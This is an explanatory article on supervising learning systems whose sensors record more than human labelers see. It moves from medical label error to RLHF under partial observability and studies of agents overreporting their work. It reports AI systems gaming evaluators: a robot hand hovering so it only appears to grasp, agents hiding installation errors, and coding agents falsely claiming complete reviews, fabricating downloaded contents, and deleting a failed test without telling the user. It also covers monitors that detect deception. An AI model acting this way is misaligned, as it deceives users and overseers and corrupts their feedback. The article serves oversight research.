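# Supervising AI systems whose sensors record what human labelers cannot see

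## How labels go wrong when the labeler sees less than the sensor

Supervised learning trains a computer model on examples paired with answers, called labels. In many projects, people supply the labels. For example, a radiologist marks a scan as normal or suspicious, or a paid worker draws a box around each pedestrian in a photograph. This works well as long as the person can perceive whatever the answer depends on, but many systems use instruments that record more than people can perceive. A radio receiver can pick up echoes from someone walking behind a wall, while the person labeling the recording sees only the wall. A CT scan can record faint changes in the tissue around an early tumor, but the radiologist may still label the scan normal.

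The *sensor record* is everything that a system's sensors deliver to it. The *labeler's view* is what the person giving the label sees of the situation, such as a color photograph of the scene or a scan displayed at one contrast setting. The *reference standard*, which engineers usually call ground truth, is the source of truth against which developers train or score a system. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), a reporting guideline, advises against the term "ground truth" because it suggests that somebody knows the absolute truth when the label may be uncertain. It traces the term to meteorology, where it meant information gathered on the ground instead of by remote sensing. That older sense is more demanding because it required evidence that the sensor had not supplied, whereas ground truth in machine learning is often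 an expert's reading of the sensor's own output.

### How a view falls short

Radar and infrared cameras work at wavelengths outside human vision, so a person can label only a visible rendering of the signal. Some sensors record events too fast for a person to follow; a radar unit, for example, may send out thousands of pulses a second. A hyperspectral camera measures light in a hundred or more narrow bands, more than a screen with red, green and blue channels can show at once. Sometimes a wall or a patient's skin blocks the labeler's view.

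The hardest shortfall to notice is when people fail to perceive a pattern that is on the screen. A dental example comes from a study cited in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a review of AI systems that look for inflamed bone around the root of a tooth. Researchers used a three-dimensional scan to find diseased regions that did not look diseased on ordinary X-rays. Statistical measures of texture in those same X-rays separated the missed regions from healthy ones, so the X-rays did contain some evidence of the disease.

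The sensor fails to record some disease, and no labeling method can recover that disease from the image. When researchers compared images of human cadaver jaws with the tissue itself, readers of a single digital X-ray detected 27% of the disease, and readers of a three-dimensional scan detected 89%. Simulated lesions in the spongy inner bone did not show on an X-ray if they were smaller than 1 millimeter at the front teeth or 3 millimeters at the molars. The texture finding suggests that the X-ray does record part of the 73% that readers missed, though it does not show how large that part is.

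### Random and systematic error

A *random label error* is a mistake that varies from labeler to labeler and so shrinks when a project pools several labels. A *systematic label error* is a mistake that every labeler with the same view makes on the same cases, and pooling leaves it where it was. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give this distinction a form borrowed from survey research. They write the error in one label as a sum:

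error = β + ρ + σ

Here β is the labeling error that comes from the item (a blurred or ambiguous image misleads everyone), ρ is the error from the labeler (one person is less trained, or leans toward one answer), and σ is the error from the moment (fatigue, distraction). Asking the same person again averages out σ. Asking more people also averages out ρ, provided their leanings differ. Neither step reduces β, which includes errors caused by a limit on what all the labelers can see.

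Labeling errors that come only from difficult cases do less damage than one might expect. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (Ahfock, 2021) examines labelers who split over ambiguous cases in proportion to the true odds. Their disagreement carries information, so a simple statistical model can learn more from several sets of their labels than from one set of true labels. Labelers who share a blind spot don't split this way. If a scan's abnormality is invisible to all of them, for example, they all label the scan normal.

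### What a model learns from wrong labels

Training moves a model toward the most common label among similar records. Suppose the label depends only on what the labeler sees, and that this view can be computed from the sensor record, as a color picture can be computed from a hyperspectral image. Then the label is a function of the record, *label = h(v(x))*, where *x* is the record, *v* the rendering and *h* the labeler's judgment. A flexible model with enough data and training time can learn this function in full. Training counts every departure from it as an error, even when the departure is correct, so the model ends up copying the labeler's mistakes along with everything else. In the dental case, Alkhattab and Bokhary write that training on human labels teaches the model to discard the signal that the readers missed.

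Labels can also come from later events or measurements, such as a biopsy result, a diagnosis made two years after a scan, or a collision. These *outcome labels* contain mistakes too, but a swapped tissue sample or a clerical error leaves no trace in the scan, so a model cannot learn to predict it, and over many similar scans the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, worked out when this holds. Take a yes-or-no question. Let η(x) be the probability that a case with record *x* is truly positive, and let ρ(x) now stand for the probability that its label is wrong, equal for positive and negative cases. The probability of a positive label is then

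η(x)(1 − ρ(x)) + (1 − η(x))ρ(x),

and its distance from one half is (η(x) − ½)(1 − 2ρ(x)). As long as ρ(x) is below one half, that distance keeps its sign, so the more common label is still the right one. Errors in 30% of labels shrink the margin to 40% of its size and do not reverse it. The price is a slower approach to the truth. With error rates of at most 30%, the model's avoidable mistakes about the truth are at most 2.5 times its avoidable mistakes in predicting the faulty labels.

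If labelers mislabel more than half of the records of a particular kind, more data stops helping and makes the model more firmly wrong about them. A dataset can have 96% correct labels overall and still be wrong every time on one kind of tumor. Labelers don't have to miss every case for the model to learn the wrong answer. If they miss a certain tumor 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm, at most 40% of those scans carry a positive label, and the model learns to call them healthy.

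These guarantees depend on the learning method. Cannings and colleagues simulated data with 30% of labels flipped and one class nine times as common as the other. Two standard methods approached the lowest achievable error of 7.0% as the data grew, but a third, linear discriminant analysis, stayed above it even with large samples. Developers also usually can't confirm from the labels alone that the guarantees apply. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that the best rule cannot be learned without knowing the error rates, except when there are two equally common classes. Statistical corrections therefore need information about the error rates from a source other than the labels.

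Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, compared random and constant labeling errors by damaging labels on purpose. They trained four types of network to outline brain tumors on MRI slices and scored the results by their overlap with undamaged outlines. Randomly warping the training outlines, even unrealistically strongly, lowered the score by 4% to 6%. Shifting every outline by 5 pixels lowered it by about 10%, and a constant shift of 30 pixels lowered it by about 53% for three of the networks and 27% for the fourth.

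The design makes random error look somewhat less harmful than it would be in practice. The software drew a fresh warp each time it loaded an outline, so a network saw many versions of the same tumor, scattered around the true shape, whereas a person's slip stays in the dataset unchanged. When Vorontsov and Kadoury instead paired some images with the wrong outlines and kept those pairings fixed, the network did worse than if they had discarded the images. Random error is therefore harmful too, though more data can usually make up for it. Similarly, for text, *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that models robust to artificial label noise were not robust to human errors, because human mistakes correlate with the wording and a model can learn them.

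A model can therefore outdo its labels only if the labeling errors are unpredictable from the sensor record, or rare enough on every kind of record that the correct label remains the more common one. When people label the same images the model sees, their errors sometimes meet this condition. Zhang, Hann and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning with attention supervision for automated motion artefact detection*, trained a network to detect motion damage in 2,568 heart MRI images, using a single experienced operator's scores for six segments of each image. The network and operator agreed on every segment in 79% of the images. A second reader, who did not see the earlier scores, rescored the rest and agreed with the network 83.0% of the time and with the operator 61.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lapses of attention during long, repetitive work may explain the operator's clear errors.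 Such lapses leave no trace in the image, so a network cannot learn to reproduce them. The second reader knew that these cases were disputed. That reader also had the same kind of view as the operator, so a check like this can expose slips but not anything missing from both readers' view.

### A worked example

Take 1,000 scans, of which 100 show disease in the sensor record, and suppose that 40 of those 100 look normal in the labeler's view. Five labelers read every scan. Each errs at random on 10% of cases, independently of the others, and the majority decides. At least three of the five must slip on the same scan for the vote to go wrong, which happens with probability

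10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9% of cases. With nine labelers the figure falls below 0.1%. The 40 hidden cases stay where they were, because every labeler is looking at a picture in which there is nothing to find.

If we ignore the few remaining random errors, the finished labels mark 60 scans as diseased. We can score two models against these labels: one that has learned to copy the labelers, and one that was trained on later diagnoses and finds all 100 diseased scans. Precision is the share of a model's positive calls that the labels also mark as diseased.

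| | Scans flagged | Confirmed by the labels | Precision against the labels | Disease actually found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the labelers | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60 of 100 |
| Model that finds everything | 100 | 60 | 60% | 100 of 100 |

The better model scores much worse because its 40 extra finds count as false alarms. A developer who chooses by this score will discard it.

Software that searches for label errors offers limited protection. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) describe an audit that trains a model on part of a dataset, predicts the labels of the rest and looks for groups of images where confident predictions and labels disagree. They caution that without independently verified labels, the result is a proxy that may also reflect the model's systematic errors. Their method for correcting the bias needs a reference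 group of images with cleaner labels. In the worked example no such group exists, and a model that copies the labelers produces no disagreements for the audit to flag.

How often does real evaluation look like this? Of the 44 dental AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary coded, 33 scored the model against a human reading of the very image the model had received, and one did not disclose its source. The two reviewers worked out what a score of that kind would mean if the model simply reproduced its readers:

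true sensitivity = S_model × S_reader + (1 − specificity) × (1 − S_reader)

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or model finds, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it correctly passes. S_model is the model's sensitivity, measured, like its specificity, against the readers' labels. S_reader is the readers' sensitivity, measured against independent evidence. With a reported sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.98 and readers who find 27% of diseased cases, the result is 0.26.

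That figure describes a scenario, and a given model may do better or worse. A network that has not copied its readers perfectly may flag some of what they missed, for instance because a faint lesion resembles the obvious ones. We cannot tell whether it does by scoring it against the readers' labels. One commercial product line reached a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with two people reading the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study that compared it with three-dimensional scans that two specialists had read separately. The clinicians in the second study reached 65.3%. The two studies also differed in size and in patients, so we don't know how much of the drop is due to the reference standard.

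### Agreement between readers

Experts often disagree about medical images. The review *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024) found estimates of variability within and between observers from 5% to 40%, depending on the specialty. In a study cited by Alkhattab and Bokhary, two blinded specialists read 1,717 dental X-rays and differed on 22% of the teeth. Their kappa was 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For findings on chest X-rays, *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) cites values from 0.24 to 0.63. Experts also disagree with published labels. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each checked 120 images from each of two widely used collections labeled by software,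 and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels.

The usual response is to try to increase agreement among labelers. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, first alone and then in two panels that discussed their differences online. Majority votes were more reproducible than single readings, and discussion improved reproducibility further for some findings. In another study of chest X-rays, which Kulkarni and colleagues cite, discussion raised consensus from 41.8% to 96.8%. Some of that gain is surely real, since a colleague can point out something that others overlooked. But agreement would be just as high if everyone on a panel had missed the same finding.

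Breast screening shows how often two readers may miss the same cancer. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analyzed mammograms of 401,682 women in England, each read independently by two people. The readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later ones, but agreement is easy when most women have no cancer. Among women who had a cancer diagnosis by the time of their next screen, the readers still agreed about 90% of the time, but in many of these cases they agreed to send the woman home. This happened to 461 of 1,279 such women at first screens (36%) and 2,464 of 5,577 at later ones (44%). If each reader's misses had been unrelated to the other's, the rates would have been about 17% and 24%. Some of these cancers had probably not yet formed, or were too small for any mammogram to show, so not every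 joint pass was an error. But the excess does show that two readers' judgments of the same image are far from statistically independent.

Labelers who agree closely can also be accurate. Çapar, Hasırcı and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists*, asked two experts to look for nine incidental findings on 500 panoramic dental X-rays. The experts' kappa was 0.86, and each found roughly 90% of the findings identified on separately read three-dimensional scans. Those scans were needed to establish the experts' accuracy, because the kappa could have been just as high if both had missed the same findings.

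### Systems that act

An agent, meaning a program or robot that takes actions, changes the situation that a person then judges, whereas a classifier only sorts the records it receives and cannot change what its labelers saw. Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the results and developers adjust the agent to produce whatever the ratings favor. This optimizes the agent to satisfy the person's judgment, even where that judgment misses something.

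When people rate a cleaning robot from a photograph of the floor, dirt under the carpet looks the same as dirt in the bin, and the carpet is closer. The raters work under *partial observability*, meaning they see only part of what matters. Suppose they misjudge one in a hundred of the results that ordinary cleaning produces. A classifier trained on their ratings would have an error rate of around 1%, because it has no influence over which cases it sees. The robot's actions determine which results the raters see, so if the misjudged results are easier to reach and earn the same rating, training can shift its behavior toward them until they are the usual outcome, without any intention to deceive. Adding raters who look at the same photograph would not prevent this, and nobody could have predicted it from the low error rate measured beforehand, though existing theory does address when feedback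 from partial views teaches an agent the wrong behavior.

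## Agents rewarded by people who see only part of their work

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to grasping, and the researchers trained the hand toward the behavior they picked. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

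The evaluators saw a flat picture, in which a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This improved the evaluators' view without changing the training method. The case was easy because someone noticed the trick and a few lines were enough to supply the missing information about depth. Companies have since used the same kind of training on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other language models, whose work is much harder to show in a picture.

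### How people's choices become behavior

The hand learned through RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, built it as a loop:

1. The agent acts, at first at random, and the software cuts its behavior into short clips.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. The software fits a *reward model*, a function that scores behavior, so that the clips people preferred get the higher totals.
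4. The agent practices by trial and error, and training strengthens the actions that earn high scores from the reward model.
5. The software picks new pairs of clips, favoring those where it is least sure which is better, and the loop starts again.

The loop needs little human effort. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, while it practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time. No person saw most of what the robot did, so the reward model scored it alone. Nothing in the loop compares a clip with what happened in the simulator, so the person's choice is the only evidence about whether the agent succeeded.

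### What training learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what this loop teaches an agent when people see only part of its work. It helps to begin with a person who sees everything. Let *s* be the full sequence of states that the world passes through during one attempt at a task. Each state has a reward *R*, which stands for how much the person cares about it, and the *return* of the attempt is the sum

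G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The true value of a policy, J, is the average return of the sequences it produces.

People do not always pick the better of two attempts, but they pick it more often when the difference is large. The usual model, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability of preferring *s* to *s′* as

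σ(k(G(s) − G(s′))), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *k* measures how reliably the person tells good attempts from bad ones. If k = 1 and one attempt is worth one point more than the other, the person picks the better one 73% of the time. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so with enough comparisons the software can infer the differences from the choices. That gives it G up to a constant. Adding a constant to every return does not change which policy is best, so RLHF would learn the right goal.

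Now suppose that the person sees only *O(s)*, for example a log file or a video of the attempt. The person forms a belief B about which sequences could lie behind it, and judges the attempt by its average return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s″ given O(s)) × G(s″), summed over all possible sequences s″.

The choice formula stays the same, with G_obs in place of G. The software works backward from the choices as before, without accounting for the change, so it recovers G_obs. Training therefore maximizes J_obs, the average of G_obs, which measures how good the agent's work looks to the person. Two attempts that look identical get the same score, however different they are. But the agent can react to the whole state, including the part the person never sees.

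An evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not have this problem. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J, even if the evaluator sees nothing, because the evaluator could calculate what the policy will achieve on average. The problem arises when the evaluator's belief about the agent doesn't match what it does. Evaluators rarely know an agent's policy, and training keeps changing it, so a belief that was once reasonable may become wrong.

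### Overestimation, underestimation and two kinds of failure

A person who sees only part of an attempt can overestimate or underestimate it. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of an attempt as E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and the underestimation error as E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the averages of these errors over the attempts a policy produces.

Suppose a robot hand's grasp is worth 10 points and hovering in front of the object is worth 0. Both produce the same picture, and evaluators are 80% sure that it shows a grasp, so both look worth 8. Hovering then has an overestimation error of 8, and a real grasp has an underestimation error of 2. If real attempts also visibly fail one time in ten and then score 0, they are worth 9 points on average but look worth 7.2. Hovering always looks worth 8, so training will favor it.

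A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. In other words, the evaluator overrates the work more and rewards the agent more. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

*Overjustification* means that a policy lowers the average underestimation error but also has a lower true value, *J*, than it could have. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the full hour on it. The advisor ends up better informed, but the research suffers because they have no time left to plan what comes next.

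Their main theorem is that when RLHF learns the wrong policy from partial views, at least one of these failures must be present. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that people choose according to the formula above, and that training has enough data to find a policy that maximizes J_obs. The theorem compares this policy with a truly optimal one, in cases where the learned policy is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not maximize J_obs.

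The proof is short. For any single attempt, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over attempts gives

Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J.

The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so its right-hand side is larger. Its left-hand side must be larger too, so it must have a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻, or both. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

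The theorem doesn't specify how often RLHF learns a wrong policy or how much value is lost when it does. An evaluator's error also doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which people overrate the best available policy, and others in which people underrate a policy that still isn't the best.

### An installation that fails quietly

To see when each failure appears, Lang and colleagues analyze an agent that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the user loses a further *r* points because the failure stays hidden.

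The evaluator reads only the log, where every successful installation leaves a message. If the log contains only the driver's message, the agent may have stopped after installing the driver, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and suppressed the error. Let *h* be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure after seeing such a log.

A failure that appears in the log brings the total to 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure looks like a mixture of stopping, worth 1, and hiding, worth −4 − r, so on average it looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding therefore pays whenever 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means whenever

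h < 5/(5 + r).

If a hidden failure lowers the rating by one extra point, the evaluator has to be at least 5/6 (about 83%) sure that there is a failure behind a silent log for hiding failures to stop improving the agent's rating. If it lowers the rating by five extra points, the threshold falls to 50%. The more people dislike concealment, the less suspicious they need to be, because even a small suspicion then lowers their rating of a silent log by a lot.

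The table shows the three plans in two situations, with r = 1.

| After installing the driver | True value, CUDA works 50% of the time | Apparent value, h = 50% | True value, CUDA works 10% of the time | Apparent value, h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the best plan is to try CUDA without hiding errors. Hiding them looks better to the evaluator, so training selects that plan instead. It is half a point worse than the best plan, and the evaluator overrates its result by 1.5 points on average.

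In the second case, the CUDA installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But a very suspicious evaluator reads the silent log as a likely cover-up and rates stopping very poorly. Training therefore selects an open attempt, a behavior called overjustification. The attempt usually fails, and the agent loses 3.5 points by making it, but the visible failure proves that the agent is not hiding one.

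Moderate suspicion from the evaluator would not help here. When CUDA works less than a third of the time, stopping is the best plan, but ordinary RLHF does not choose it for any value of *h*. An agent that tries CUDA with errors suppressed either visibly succeeds or leaves exactly the log it would have left by stopping, so trying can raise the evaluator's opinion of it but never lower it.

A second example leads to needless logging. The agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, a library called NumPy. This time the log shows only errors unless the agent turns on detailed ("verbose") logging. The user dislikes reading long logs, so verbose logging loses a point. Success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, and the installation works half the time. The best plan is to install NumPy without verbose logging.

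With these numbers, if the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, the agent learns to skip NumPy and get credit for installing it. Below 30%, the agent learns to install it with verbose logging, which the user did not want. Training never selects the quiet installation at any level of trust, because skipping always produces a silent log, while trying to install quietly produces one only when the installation works.

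Lang and colleagues also trained small simulated agents across a range of penalties and beliefs. In the CUDA task, behavior switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy task, it matched the prediction except in four cases.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

If the software knew what evaluators believe when they see a given log, it could take this into account when it interprets their choices. Lang and colleagues ask how much it could then learn about what people want. Write **B** for the operation that turns a return function into the average returns an evaluator would assign to each observation, and **Γ** for the operation that turns rewards for single states into returns for whole sequences. Another return function G̃ explains all the evaluator's choices just as well as the true G if and only if

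G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ lies in ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**.

The constant *c* is harmless. The term ker **B** is the set of changes to the return function that average out to zero, under the evaluator's belief, for every possible observation, and so have no effect on any choice. The term im **Γ** is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of the two sets the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the choices determine what the person wants. Otherwise, even unlimited feedback from this evaluator can't determine it.

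They tested the correction on the two installation tasks with a simulated evaluator, and gave the software the evaluator's exact beliefs. The reward model was trained on the choice probabilities for 28 pairs of sequences, and in each case all ten training runs produced the same policy.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF corrected for the belief | Best plan |
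|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose logging | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Ordinary RLHF was wrong in all four cases, and the corrected version was wrong in one. That error remains because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The software can learn only the average value of these two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the software could add 100 points to success with suppression and subtract 100 from success without it, without changing any choice. An agent trained on such a reward function learns to hide errors.

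In the NumPy task, a silent log also has two possible explanations, but the visible outcomes already determine the value of stopping. The ratings of silent logs then determine the one remaining unknown, the value of a success that leaves a silent log. The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity as the first, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck, so theory guarantees only two of the three successes. They also describe a case where some return functions that fit all the feedback lead to worse behavior than ordinary RLHF would.

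The correction also requires someone to know the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a slightly wrong belief model leads to only a slightly wrong return function. But real evaluators differ, and nobody has in mind a probability for every possible history of a computer system.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether the hand holds the object. An attempt has true features λ, and an evaluator who sees part of it believes that it has features ε. If *R* lists how much the evaluator values each feature, the true return is the sum of λ × R over the features, while the feedback reflects the sum of ε × R. If evaluators praise the hovering hand and the software has the information that they believed it was grasping, it can credit the praise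 to grasping and give hovering no reward.

The same description covers people who see everything and still misjudge it, for instance because they cannot follow a mathematical proof. Lang and Forré show that the feedback determines the return if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations span the combinations of features that can occur. A person's features cannot be listed exactly, but they prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can. Their work is theoretical, and they suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, assuming these can be translated into human concepts.

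Some evidence suggests that evaluators' beliefs also matter in practice. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a study in which priming people with different ideas about an agent's capabilities changed which behavior they preferred. For example, a person might favor a short route past a hazard, assuming the agent will steer well. If the trained agent steers badly, a longer and safer route would have been better. Beliefs about the agent affect feedback even when people see the same clips, which makes those beliefs harder to model.

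Both approaches keep the evaluators' partial view and aim to interpret their feedback better. Lang and colleagues also mention ways to get better information, such as letting evaluators question the system about hidden facts, or combining a few harder-to-collect judgments based on the full state with many easier ones.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant can hide information even when its training has not gone wrong. In the paper's model, the assistant has exactly the same goals as the person it helps, but only the person knows those goals at the start. Each of them sees part of the situation.

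An action *interferes with observation* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but gave the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second by scrambling the first, without knowing the true state. Deleting lines from a log is an example of such interference.

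Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why an assistant with the right goals might do this:

- It may know something that it can communicate only through what it hides. Imagine an assistant that has tested two programs and has no way to send a message. By hiding the manual of the program that failed, it tells the user which one to choose.
- It may need to learn what the person wants. If people simply take whatever option looks best at the moment, the assistant can learn about their preferences by changing what they see. This reason disappears if the person can state their preferences directly, or acts with the assistant's learning in mind.
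- It may want to prevent mistakes. Some people choose worse when they have complete information, and removing some of it can make the decision easier.

The first reason seems to conflict with a classic result in decision theory, that free information never hurts someone who uses it well. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by looking at whole policies. A single act of hiding can be useful because the pattern of what the assistant hides gives the person information. But there is always an optimal pair of policies for the assistant and the person in which the assistant does not interfere with what the person sees.

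The person also has to know how the assistant behaves. Someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though with more uncertainty, which is why Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception. Someone who doesn't know the policy may see no manual and conclude that the program has none. A suppressed message therefore gives overseers a reason to investigate an agent, but is not enough to show that the agent's goals are wrong.

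### From small models to agents in use

These examples can be criticized for having only a handful of states and assuming an evaluator who calculates averages over every possible history. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not behave this way, but they argue that the assumption favors RLHF, because people who reason less well should cause problems at least as bad.

They also give an example that applies to any evaluator who can judge only by appearances. There are three outcomes, and the best looks exactly like the worst. An agent that aims for the best outcome occasionally gets the middling one, which looks different, while an agent that aims for the worst always gets it. If the evaluator prefers the appearance shared by the best and worst outcomes, training selects the worst, because aiming for it produces that appearance every time. If the evaluator prefers the other appearance,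 training selects the middling outcome. So no rule for choosing between appearances leads the agent to the best outcome. The example doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure.

The theory assumes that what people see depends only on the state of the world. But a modern coding agent usually ends its work by writing a report, and its user may read little else, so the agent itself writes much of what the labeler sees. In this respect, evaluators have a harder job in practice than in the theory.

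Several recent studies compare these reports with the record of what the agent did. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files and checked which files they opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agents did not read every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or more than half of all runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either stated that the review was complete or left out that it wasn't. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed about 1.8 times as many planted defects as agents that had read every file. The test checks only whether the agent did the work it reported, so it requires no guess about the agent's intentions.

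Agents can also mislead users when a tool breaks. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) disrupted the environments of 11 agents and found misleading reports from all of them. One agent that was supposed to download a file made up the contents, saved them without being asked to, and told the user that the task had succeeded. Checking that the file existed would not have revealed the deception.

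Rates in everyday use look much lower, partly because the studies count different things. Selena Zhang's study for the research organization Transluce, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), used a language model to judge real coding sessions. The model flagged severe overselling of success, meaning blatant or consequential cases, in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then marked the set of tests as converted. It mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning but not in its summary for the user.

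In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Dongmei Zhang (2026) studied sessions, drawn from the same public dataset, in which the agent later admitted a false report. Overstated success was the most common kind of false report, and resolving one took an average of 4.3 further user messages and almost 13 minutes. This kind of sample cannot include false reports that nobody questioned, and those matter most for feedback because the user would have rated the work as a success.

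These studies show that agents overstate their work to people who can't see it, as the theory would predict, but not that human feedback caused this. Companies train agents on many kinds of signal, including automatic tests, and an agent might also skip files and misreport what it did because it lost track of a long task. Lang and Forré cite more direct evidence from experiments in which language models trained with RLHF led evaluators with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

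*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) varied what a model believed about its grader, and compared an early and a late version of the model from the same reinforcement learning run. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty, and others learned the reverse. The early version broke an explicit promise in 40% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much wider for the late version, which broke the promise in only 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify a log. Further training seems to have made this model's honesty depend more on what it thought would earn a reward. One would expect this from an agent optimized for J_obs, although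 the comparison covers only one model.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the cases so far, the agent knows more than the evaluator about what happened. But the evaluator also knows what they want, which the agent doesn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies both gaps together, with an example about a warehouse robot.

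The robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its depth cameras and force sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The operator on the floor cannot read these sensors. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. For her, the fast retrieval is worth 430 points on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points

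and would let the robot go ahead. She would step in only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%.

The robot can ask her to review the plan, which loses 100 points because of the delay. But if she treats the request as routine and decides from her earlier estimate, she will approve the plan anyway. The robot can foresee this, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she would infer the hazard from the request and stop the retrieval. Tong calculates that this understanding adds 96 points per decision on average, even allowing for the robot's uncertainty about how much she minds accidents.

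The harm in this example occurs because the operator doesn't know what a request means, so the channel carries no information. Nobody deceives anyone, and the robot has no reward for looking good. Tong shows that repetition can help, since the operator learns from accidents and from earlier requests, but the first accident may be serious.

An agent that gains from its evaluator's mistakes needs a different remedy. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second AI model, the monitor, which reads the complete record of what the agent did and looks for deception. A third model, the verifier, checks each accusation against the record. The monitor earns *c* points for a correct accusation, earns nothing for correctly reporting no deception, and loses *c* points for a mistake. The agent receives its usual reward minus a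 penalty proportional to the monitor's score.

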